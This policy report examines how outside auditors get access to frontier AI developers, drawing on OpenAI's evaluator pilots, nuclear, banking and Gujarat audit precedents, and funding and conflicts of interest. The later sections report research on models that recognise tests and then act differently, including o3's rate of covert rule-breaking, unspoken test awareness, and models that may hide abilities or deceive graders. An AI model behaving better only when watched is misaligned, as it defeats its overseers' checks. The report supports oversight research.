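METR described fuller access in its October 2026 proposal for alignment assessments. The proposal is meant to establish the worst plausible outcomes from a developer's AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Ideally, METR's researchers would have much the same use of the company's code and infrastructure, including its training code and simulation tools, as an employee studying the same questions.

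With such access, an evaluator could run retraining experiments like those METR had proposed for incident investigations. If a model started deceiving its graders halfway through training, the evaluator could change the reward and retrain from an earlier checkpoint to see whether the deception still appeared. Records alone may show that deception and high rewards occurred together, but not that the rewards caused the deception.

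OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's pilot would be "less expansive" than the proposal. METR can read records from the chosen run, question its checkpoints and design experiments to bring out misbehaviour. OpenAI's list of METR's access does not mention training code, although the company says some assessors will get source code when they need it for their work. OpenAI also limited the first phase to a single run, its largest reinforcement learning run so far. That is a sensible place to start, but METR could not tell from one run whether the same behaviour occurred elsewhere.

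The assessors' access falls further short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that it was very narrow, that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. An evaluator could find leads in Slack that no list of documents would provide, such as a complaint about a monitor that keeps failing or a joke about a model that cheats. Interviews help in a similar way because, as Von Arx said, "They tell you what you're missing."

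Mother Jones also objected that OpenAI could give each assessor different terms. This complaint is weaker, because someone reviewing written tests does not need the same access as someone examining a training run. It would be a serious problem if OpenAI gave the least access to the evaluator asking the most awkward question. Outsiders will be better able to judge whether that happened once the reports come out.

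OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It also has a process for giving assessors formal statements about what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on frontier assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Starting with pilots is reasonable because there is no established standard for safely giving outsiders staff-level access to a frontier developer. AI companies also worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, as The Straits Times noted. But the lack of a standard does not explain why OpenAI fell short of its own promise, which did not depend on one. More than 100 people had also signed a detailed set of minimum conditions two months earlier. OpenAI could have adopted some of these, such as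 private conversations with any employee who wanted one, at little risk to its secrets.

Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for choosing credible partners and valuable questions when nobody forced it to, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI tied the pilots to the White House Accord without mentioning the September pledge, which suggests to him that it is retreating from the stronger promise. He hopes the pilots will lead to it.

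EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot in ways that might prevent a definitive finding. The report may only describe the restrictions that Apollo had disclosed in November, so it is not good evidence of a new dispute. An inconclusive pilot could still be useful if Apollo explains exactly which missing access prevented a conclusion.

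### Resident inspectors and bank examiners

For decades, other industries have had outside inspectors working inside the companies they oversee. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses American reactors, has stationed inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s. Federal rules give a resident inspector "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", subject to checks for security and safety. The plant must provide an office, and its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to.

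Resident inspectors at nuclear plants follow a national programme but choose many of the individual items they inspect. They walk through the plant, watch the control room and read workers' fault reports. They are already on site if something goes wrong, so the same person can look for problems and respond to them. Their agency can fine the owner or order it to shut down a reactor. An embedded evaluator at OpenAI can write a critical report, but the company doesn't have to stop a training run because of it.

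The NRC generally limits an inspector to seven years at one plant, because someone who spends years among the same people may start to see problems the way they do. This is a form of capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests or share the outlook of the company it oversees. The drawback of rotation is that the new inspector knows the plant less well than the one who left.

Inspectors with good access can also fail to recognise what warning signs mean, even if they haven't been captured. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The damage had developed over years, while the NRC had inspectors at the plant. The NRC's own review concluded that both the agency and the plant's owner had failed to follow up on warning signs.

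Banking offers more evidence about capture. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Reserve have long stationed teams of examiners at the largest American banks. The OCC generally rotates the head of each team every five years, and a 2004 law bars senior examiners from taking a job with a bank for a year after they stop overseeing it.

After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to investigate what had gone wrong with its supervision. His 2009 report found that examiners had been too deferential to the banks, and one person he interviewed said they had seen regulatory capture set in within three weeks. Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, later alleged that the New York Fed fired her for refusing to soften a finding about how the bank handled conflicts of interest. The New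 York Fed denied this, and the courts dismissed her lawsuit.

Wells Fargo employees opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. The OCC's 2017 review of its own work found that its examiners had known of 700 whistleblower complaints about sales incentives in 2010, years before the scandal, but had not followed them up properly. The cause may have been capture, poor judgement or too much work, which are hard to tell apart from outside. Most evidence about capture therefore comes from interviews and individual failures, and there is little reliable measurement of how common it is.

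A six-week or four-month pilot is too short for the slow capture that rotating staff is meant to prevent. But the interview in Beim's report suggests that some capture happens quickly, and an evaluating organisation that hopes for a second, deeper engagement has a reason to be agreeable in the first. Rotating its staff would not remove that incentive. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which address the risk that an individual evaluator is trying to win a job or will take secrets to a competitor.

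The AI pilots are ahead of banking on public reporting. Apollo and Transluce will publish reports and describe the limits of their access. American bank examiners' reports are confidential, so the public usually learns their findings only when an agency takes formal action or a scandal breaks. Apollo and Transluce have no legal power to make the company act, so publication matters more for them than for bank examiners.

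### Who decides what to look at

METR's alignment assessment is the most proactive of the four pilots, but OpenAI chose the training run. METR is free to investigate that run but cannot switch to another if it suspects the problem is there.

Apollo is harder to classify because it is proactive in choosing the subject but mostly reactive in the investigation itself. It published its four claims before OpenAI announced the pilot, so it largely wrote its own questions. But if it came across a serious problem in a model outside the agreement, it would need OpenAI's consent to pursue it.

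Transluce is closer to a reactive auditor. It reviews tests that OpenAI wrote and selected, although it can run some of its own and request more during the review. Goodfire chooses its technical methods, but its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers, so it is better described as a contractor than as either type of auditor.

An evaluator with the access described in the AI Evaluator Forum letter could take the initiative in nearly all its work once inside the company. It could read what senior safety staff read, follow unexpected leads and speak privately to whoever knew more. But the company would still decide whether to let the evaluator in and whether to invite it back. The owner of a nuclear plant, by contrast, cannot end a resident inspector's posting because it dislikes the findings.

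## Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor that hopes to return to a company next year has something to lose by writing a harsh report this year. If the company also pays the auditor, the loss could be several years of income. A simple inequality shows when it pays to soften the report:

F > p × L

F is the future income the auditor would lose by reporting honestly, p is the chance that someone exposes a softened report, and L is what the auditor would then lose through fines, lawsuits and departing clients.

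Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $1 million a year from an AI company and expects to keep the work for four more years (all these figures are invented). It finds a serious fault and believes that reporting it plainly would end the relationship, so F is $4 million. If the chance of exposure is 5 per cent and exposure would cost $20 million, the expected penalty is only $1 million, and softening the report pays. Several reforms could change this:

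| Reform | Term it changes | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| A third party assigns auditors at random, for a fixed fee | F | Falls to about zero, so the auditor gains nothing by softening |
| A central fund pays, but the company still chooses the auditor | Hardly any | F stays near $4 million |
| A second auditor re-checks one report in five | p | Rises to 24 per cent, for an expected penalty of $4.8 million |
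| The auditor must leave after two more years | F | Falls to $2 million, still above the expected penalty |
| Courts make the auditor liable for harm | L | Would have to exceed $80 million |

A central fund does little by itself because a lenient auditor would still get more work. Rotation would be enough in the example if the next auditor was likely enough to notice the softened finding to raise p above 10 per cent. Liability is limited by the auditor's assets, so a small auditor that does not have $80 million cannot lose that much.

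Few auditors consciously make this calculation. An auditor who likes a client and wants to keep the work may sincerely read ambiguous evidence in the client's favour. The threat of exposure probably does little to correct a bias the auditor doesn't know about, so this is a reason to prefer reforms that reduce F.

Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor that takes no fee still needs the developer's goodwill to see future models, so its F can also be large. A nonprofit whose donors support it because it can see unreleased models could also lose funding if it lost access.

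### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these reforms comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested several of the reforms together (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

From 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat needed a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visited three times, measured pollution in the plant's air and water, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. Plants chose and paid their auditors, though an audit firm could work for a plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor that filed inaccurate reports. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

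The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The old system continued at 240 of them. At the other 233, chosen at random, the researchers and the regulator changed four things for the audits of 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
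- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system, where the auditors did not know that anyone might check their work. These auditors had falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just under the limit, where a reading attracts little attention.

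The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from better auditors signing up. This is encouraging because some psychologists had argued that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved with a client. But some false reporting continued. Under the new system, 39 per cent of auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the colleges' readings.

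About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The reduction was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and limiting their influence reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

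The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The rise was probably small because an honest report changed little for a plant just above the limit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in most cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but rarely when a plant was slightly over.

The researchers estimated the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and, much more tentatively, the benefit at $7,300. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, reports that the regulator reformed its system in 2015 and began requiring random assignment of auditors.

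The plants received all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. However, auditors' pollution readings jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. The old system already had rotation and a severe penalty, yet false reports were common. In the inequality, L was large on paper, but p was close to zero because hardly anyone checked.

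### Applying the result to AI

Gujarat had 42 audit firms to assign at random in the first year. According to Brundage and colleagues, only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on safety evaluations of frontier AI in January 2026, and they specialised. A random draw might send experts on deception to assess biological weapons risks. If the draw included only qualified groups, there might be just two or three, and the company could guess which it would get.

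AI auditing is also much less standardised than chimney sampling. Two teams that sample the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar numbers, so a large gap suggests that one of them made its numbers up. But AI auditors assessing whether a model would sabotage its developer might use different tests and honestly disagree. Paying them to match a second opinion could even make audits worse, because an auditor with an unusual but correct concern would lose money by raising it.

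Frequent reassignment would also waste effort, because an AI auditor may need weeks to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in fields where getting to know a client takes a lot of work. This weakens the company's influence over the auditor without discarding that knowledge each year.

The regulator in Gujarat could close a plant that failed to submit an audit, but about three in ten plants in the study filed none in a given year, some claiming they were exempt. An AI company that dislikes a randomly assigned evaluator can usually refuse it.

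The basic problem also appears in fields that depend more on judgement. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business at stake. The comparison was observational, but rating a company's debt resembles judging an AI company's safety argument more than measuring smoke does.

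Re-checking may be the easiest part of the Gujarat system to copy, because some parts of an AI audit have right answers. A second auditor could recount a staff survey, confirm that the tested model was the one the company released, or rerun a random sample of tests. It could catch an auditor that had falsely claimed to check something, but it could not settle whether the overall risk was acceptable.

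### Enron and the reform of financial auditing

Arthur Andersen audited the American energy company Enron and also sold it consulting. According to Brundage and colleagues, Enron paid the firm about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen sometimes reviewed arrangements it had helped design, and a dispute over the accounts could put its consulting fees at risk as well as its audit fee. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, write that when signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them rather than upset a valuable client. Enron collapsed in 2001. A jury convicted Andersen of obstruction of justice the next year, and the firm gave up auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm did not recover.

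Andersen had almost everything to lose, so the threat of ruin should have kept it honest if anyone there thought exposure was likely. But a firm's interests can differ from those of the people doing the audit. A partner whose career depends on one large client may gain far more from keeping it than he expects to lose if the firm suffers years later. Incentives inside Andersen favoured satisfying the client. Even with a strict policy on fees, an AI audit organisation could have the same problem if it promotes the staff who get on best with developers.

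Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to their audit clients and required the lead partner to leave an account after five years. Both changes reduce F. The Act also created a nonprofit, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to inspect audits and to investigate and fine auditors, which raises p and L. The board could also bar a firm from auditing public companies.

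The company still hires and pays its auditor, although the Act moved the decision from managers to a committee of independent directors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission told Congress that companies should have to change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not require it. The oversight board's inspectors have since repeatedly raised concerns about careless work and box-ticking. Better oversight has evidently not solved these problems, but the inspections have made them more widely known.

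Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a nonprofit that would set standards, subject to government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It could use state registers of AI auditors to identify whom to inspect. Its job would be harder than that of the accounting body it is modeled on, because accountants already had detailed rules for conducting an audit. AI evaluators have little beyond minimum conditions such as AEF-1, and an inspector cannot easily fault an auditor for skipping a step that no standard requires.

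### How AI auditors get their money

AI auditors currently rely on a mixture of company fees, donations, free computing and public money. Each gives someone a different way to punish an unwelcome finding:

| Source of support | Example | What an unwelcome finding could cost the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from developers | Accenture at Anthropic | The next contract |
| Philanthropy | METR | Access to the company, or a donor who dislikes the finding |
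| Free computing credits | METR and AVERI | The credits |
| Public money | UK AI Security Institute | Political support for its budget |
| Pooled levy | Koivula and Tlaie's proposal | Future work from the fund, if companies influence its choices |

#### Fees

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its embedded evaluators. CNBC (2026) reported that Anthropic justified this by saying the work is important and urgent, but that it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Direct fees can fund a lot of work quickly, and a large consultancy can survive losing one AI client more easily than a small laboratory can. However, Andersen's size did not protect its audit of Enron.

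Private investors also fund evaluators. Vals AI, a company that tests how well models do particular professional jobs, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026. Investors expect a return, so an evaluator funded this way eventually needs paying customers. If most of those customers are AI developers, outside investment only delays the evaluator's financial dependence on the companies it evaluates.

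#### Philanthropy

METR relies mainly on donations. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's. METR's *Why donate?* rules out donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. According to CNBC, METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation.

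Donors committed roughly $71 million to METR in the six months to August 2026. That is far more than the $13.6 million METR received in contributions in 2024, though the two figures are not directly comparable because donors may pay a commitment over several years. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a single funding initiative, more than all the contributions METR reported for that year. METR plans to use the $71 million for risk assessments and incident investigations, among other things.

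Philanthropic funding lets METR turn down poor contracts and work on questions no company would pay for. But donors can change their priorities without notice, and Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. Donors also influence which risks get attention. An evaluator may publish exactly what it finds about losing control of AI while nobody funds a similar team to study, say, how companies handle users' private data.

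#### Free computing

METR accepts free use of developers' models, and AVERI has a similar policy. According to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), it refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts credits from six firms, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Brundage said AVERI took no compensation for an audit of Google DeepMind.

Credits are less worrying than cash, since nobody can pay a salary with them. But they still have value, and the company can stop giving them. Taking credits from six firms reduces dependence on any one of them, but an auditor cannot use one company's credits to test another's unreleased model. A contract signed before the audit begins could guarantee a set amount of computing, which would protect that audit but not the next one.

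#### Public money

The UK AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to Brundage and colleagues in January 2026. Governments also support private evaluators. The institute helps fund METR, which also earns a small part of its income from work for the European AI Office.

Public funding removes the company's control over the auditor's income but gives ministers some control over it, and they may want the company to succeed. A multi-year budget that ministers cannot easily cut would limit their influence. Public bodies also struggle to match the salaries that AI companies offer the same experts.

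#### A pooled levy

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would then choose and pay the assessors. A company spending between $19 billion and $100 billion a year would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. If five companies each spent $60 billion a year, the fund would receive $150 million a year, about twice what METR's donors committed in 2026.

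The Frontier Model Forum would bring together the fund's first contributors, and an independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would set requirements for assessors and rotate those working with a single company. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

Of the five arrangements, this is the closest to the Gujarat system because the company neither chooses nor pays the assessor. But the fund could become the only important customer. An assessor that offended it would lose work at every company, so companies with influence over the fund would have more power over assessors than any single client has now. Assigning qualified assessors at random, where there are enough of them, would reduce this danger.

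The levy formula would also have to count rented computing, because a developer that rents its chips from a cloud provider may have little capital spending of its own. If contributions are voluntary, a company unhappy with its assessment can stop paying. A legal duty to contribute would prevent that, but the fund would still need a way to get its assessors access to developers.

Insurers could pay for audits instead. Brundage and colleagues see them as natural customers for accurate audits, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. Koivula and Tlaie agree that lower premiums could encourage companies to accept assessments, but note that AI could cause harm on a global scale, which is much harder to insure than car accidents. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a payment model, because there is little evidence on how the alternatives perform.

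### Shares, jobs and shared donors

An auditor can have a stake in the result without receiving a fee. Many people qualified to audit frontier AI learned their skills at the companies that develop it, and some still hold shares that they cannot yet sell. If a former employee held $2 million in shares and a harsh report would cut their value by 5 per cent, she would lose $100,000 by writing it (these numbers are invented). Disclosing the shares lets readers discount her opinion, but it is safer to keep her off audits of that company until she has sold them.

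Future jobs create a similar conflict. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has an incentive to appear reasonable to that developer, whatever their current employer's policy on fees. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving from auditors to developers or the reverse. The field is so small that long cooling-off periods could exclude many of the best auditors, so the rules might cover only people who had a senior role in a particular audit.

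Companies can also put pressure on the staff an auditor needs to talk to. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. CNBC reported that two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties, which OpenAI disputed. If employees are afraid to talk, even an independently funded auditor will learn less from them.

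The broadest criticism concerns the evaluators as a group. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examined the members of the AI Evaluator Forum after its open letter called for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". He argues that many belong to one network that grew with funding from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has funded much of AI safety. In his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that support the evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators.

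One of Bak-Coleman's examples is the head of Guidelight, a Forum member, who previously worked for OpenAI and Longview Philanthropy. Another is a METR board member who was a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the charities behind the groups that inspected oil companies. He also applies METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

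He expects defenders to reply that some of the billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares or changed their minds. He answers that he objects to the structure and how it looks from outside, whatever the individuals intend. METR meets part of the criticism in its published policies, where it promises to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its assessments. But its ban on donations from AI companies' employees, as worded on its donations page, does not cover people who invest in those companies.

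Bak-Coleman's evidence shows that the connections exist but not that they have changed any finding. The direction of any bias is also unclear. A donor with shares in a developer might prefer a reassuring report, while a donor who fears human extinction might prefer an alarming one. METR's criticisms of Anthropic are evidence against simple favouritism, but they don't address the suspicion that the whole network exaggerates the dangers of AI.

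His point about legitimacy is stronger. Readers who must take these reports on trust have reason to care if the people who produce them share funders and former employers. Evaluators could publish large donors' known stakes in AI companies alongside each report. They could also have an organisation outside the network re-check a sample of their work. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges that checked the auditors did not compete with them for work from the same plants. A university department or an accounting firm with no AI clients could re-check METR's or Apollo's work, though it would first need to hire people who understand the models.

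## How auditors examine material that must stay secret

An auditor has to see inside the company, and developers have good reasons to keep much of what is there secret. But an auditor can read secret material without publishing it or taking a copy. When two companies discuss a merger, for example, the buyer may send a "clean team" to read the seller's confidential files. Its members can report whether the business is sound, but they stay out of decisions, such as setting prices, in which the information would give the buyer an unfair advantage. An AI auditor could similarly read a developer's training code in a guarded room and report whether it ever rewards the model for deceiving people, without taking any of the code away.

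### From questions to internal records

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI says outside evaluators should have "appropriate" access but does not specify what this means, as *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper divides access into three levels. With black-box access, the auditor can only send the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's inner workings. White-box access covers everything, including the weights and the documents on how the company built the model.

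These labels mostly describe how far an auditor can see into a model. An auditor choosing what to ask for would do better to start from the claim it wants to test:

| Access | A claim it can test | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Questions through the public interface | The product refuses to write attack code | Whether a cleverer question would work |
| A version without safety filters | The model could not help build a biological weapon even if its safeguards failed | Whether the testers got the best out of the model |
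| Checkpoints from training | A behaviour was absent until a certain stage | Why it appeared |
| Activations and weights | The model does not behave well only because it recognises a test | Whether the method works on unfamiliar kinds of deception |
| Training data and code | Training never rewarded deception | Whether the company actually ran the code it showed |
| Internal records and interviews | Managers followed the release policy | What nobody wrote down or mentioned |

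Auditors using the public interface can try only a limited number of questions, and their assumptions affect which ones they try. It helps if they can see the probability that the model gives to each possible next word. Suppose a model picks a dangerous option in a multiple-choice test 1 per cent of the time. An auditor who sees only the answers would need hundreds of runs to estimate that figure, but the probabilities would show it in one. However, researchers have used such probabilities to work out undisclosed details of a model's design, according to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025).

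An auditor who tests only the released product may mistake a model's refusal to do a task for an inability to do it. Testing a version without safeguards shows what the model could do for someone who stole it or got around the filters. Comparing the two versions also shows how much the safeguards contribute. Checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, help the auditor find out when an ability changed. If a model suddenly gets worse at hacking tasks late in training, the auditor can investigate whether the company removed the ability or trained the model to hide it.

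The meaning of a test result can depend on the model's training data. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. The drawing looks less impressive if the training data contained many similar pictures of animals.

If the claim is about what managers did, even complete access to the weights cannot replace internal records and interviews.

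### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues combine access, time and methods into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs are their own rough estimates:

| Level | Time | Main access | What the auditor could conclude | What it still takes on trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; the model's reasoning; written statements from the company | Standard tests revealed no dangerous ability | The company's statements | $300,000–$600,000 |
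| AAL-2, moderate | Months | A partial view inside key systems; samples of training logs; safety documents; staff from several departments | The company's tests give the results it reported, and it followed its release procedure | The samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; the right to examine any decision | The company has hidden no training run above an agreed size | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
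| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Records that reveal tampering; inspections at short notice; checks on the chips; several separate audit teams | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even assuming it tried to cheat | Nobody has found a completely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can catch mistakes and carelessness but will often miss fraud. AAL-4 would use methods from arms control. Inspectors would take some chips apart to look for tampering, and whistleblowers could earn a bounty for revealing hidden computing. Brundage and colleagues think the United States and China might need this level to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI safety.

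They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon.

Real audits do not fit neatly into these levels. METR's 11 weeks of work on AI research at Anthropic, which used internal data and staff interviews, resembles AAL-2 in some ways but covered only one subject. Goodfire's pilot at OpenAI lets it inspect a model's internals, which Brundage and colleagues reserve mainly for the higher levels, but gives it no authority over the rest of the company. If an auditor graded such a project by its deepest access, readers would trust it too much.

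### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, argues that auditors looking for deception cannot wait for AAL-3 before they look inside models. Its main reason is evaluation awareness. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that frontier models can already tell tests from real use with high reliability, and that some reason about how to respond strategically.

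In an experiment on OpenAI's o3 model, Apollo edited the model's written reasoning. Removing speculation that it was in a test raised o3's rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. Inserting such speculation lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. So o3 behaved better when its reasoning included this speculation, and an ordinary test would have made it look safer than it was. Auditors with only black-box access could not have run this experiment, because they could not have edited the reasoning.

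Auditors also can't rely on a model's written reasoning alone, because the model may recognise a test without writing that it has. When Anthropic looked for signs of such recognition in the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview, it found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for awareness the model put into words.

Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to get the model's raw reasoning, its intermediate activations, versions with weaker safeguards, and the ability to train the model further. Some developers can suppress the model's internal signals associated with being in a test, and Apollo wants evaluators to have an equivalent tool. More generally, it proposes that evaluators get every kind of access the company's own testers used, unless the company can show that the evaluators don't need it or that something else works as well.

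Parity has the advantage that outsiders' access would improve along with the company's own methods. But a company that tested its models superficially would have to give outsiders very little access. Apollo's evidence also supports the weakness of black-box tests better than it supports the power of white-box ones. Suppressing a model's recognition that it is being tested might change its behaviour in other ways, and a signal that reveals one kind of deception might not appear in another.

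### How much deeper access helps

Researchers have begun to measure what access, data and computing power each add to an audit. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors on three tasks. They varied how far these detectors could see into a model, how many of its responses they could study, and how large the detectors were, the study's measure of computing power.

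In the fairness task, the detector estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, which can range from 0 to 1. The researchers trained 1,650 simple models that made yes-or-no predictions. Going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for the larger detectors. Seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between average outputs, which anyone can measure with enough queries.

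In the manipulation task, a developer cheated by returning the model's answer to a different input from the one the auditor sent. The researchers scored detectors by how often they would rate a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Detectors given only the yes-or-no answer scored about 0.5, however many queries they had, which suggests that an auditor who relies on the company to pass on bare answers could miss this kind of cheating. On average, access to the numerical score behind the answer added 0.08, the internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05.

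The lie detection task used four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The detectors learned from conversations in which some of the models had instructions to deceive the user. One look inside the model, at the layer nearest the output, made a large difference, and deeper layers added 0.01 or less each. Averaged over the four models, the scores were roughly:

| | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
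|---|---|---|
| No view inside the model | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor with access to one internal layer and 100 conversations therefore did slightly better than one with 30 times as many conversations and no access to the model's internals. A company that refuses to reveal those internals could offer more data instead, but on average this would not fully make up for the missing access. Results also varied between models. With only the text of the reply, detectors scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, so a rule based on Gemma might give an auditor of Mistral too little access.

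The detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind of lie it was close to chance. More access or data sometimes made the result worse, perhaps because the detectors had learned the peculiarities of one kind of lie. An auditor looking for a new form of scheming would have the same problem.

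Regulators cannot infer from the experiments how much access a frontier audit needs. Two of the three tasks used tiny models, and the researchers trained the detectors using known right answers, which real auditors usually lack. Goyal and colleagues did not study access to weights, training data or company records, but they cite an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team limited to the ordinary interface failed. The researchers conclude that rules should specify access, data and computing together for each type of audit, because an auditor with less of one can sometimes compensate with more of another.

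### Ways to look without taking a copy

Companies worry that every extra person with access is another way for secrets to get out. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, sort the dangers into seven categories:

- theft of the model;
- learning enough about its training to build a similar one;
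- tampering with the model;
- getting around its safeguards;
- accidental exposure;
- theft of an evaluator's login details;
- access that stays open after the evaluation has ended.

In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model, and the complete model ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Even black-box access, which only lets outsiders query a model, carries some risk, since a rival can train its own model on the answers.

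But most of the report's examples did not involve auditors, and Hurel and colleagues say that some of the threats are hypothetical. They worked with 39 experts and had support from Google, which has an interest in how much access outsiders get. Even so, they argue against blanket restrictions and for protections matched to each kind of access, such as giving evaluators only the access they need, for a limited time.

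#### Supervised rooms

The company puts the material in its own offices, on machines that have no outside connection. The auditor signs a confidentiality agreement, reads the files under supervision, and lets the company check any notes before they leave the building. METR read the Hugging Face logs inside OpenAI's offices.

This protects the files well, but the auditor has to trust that they are complete and unaltered. The auditor can rely less on trust by choosing files at random from a full index instead of reading what the company has selected. Brundage and colleagues also suggest tracking the company's use of computing power. If the records account for only 80 per cent of it, the auditor can ask what the rest was for.

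#### Machines that the company manages

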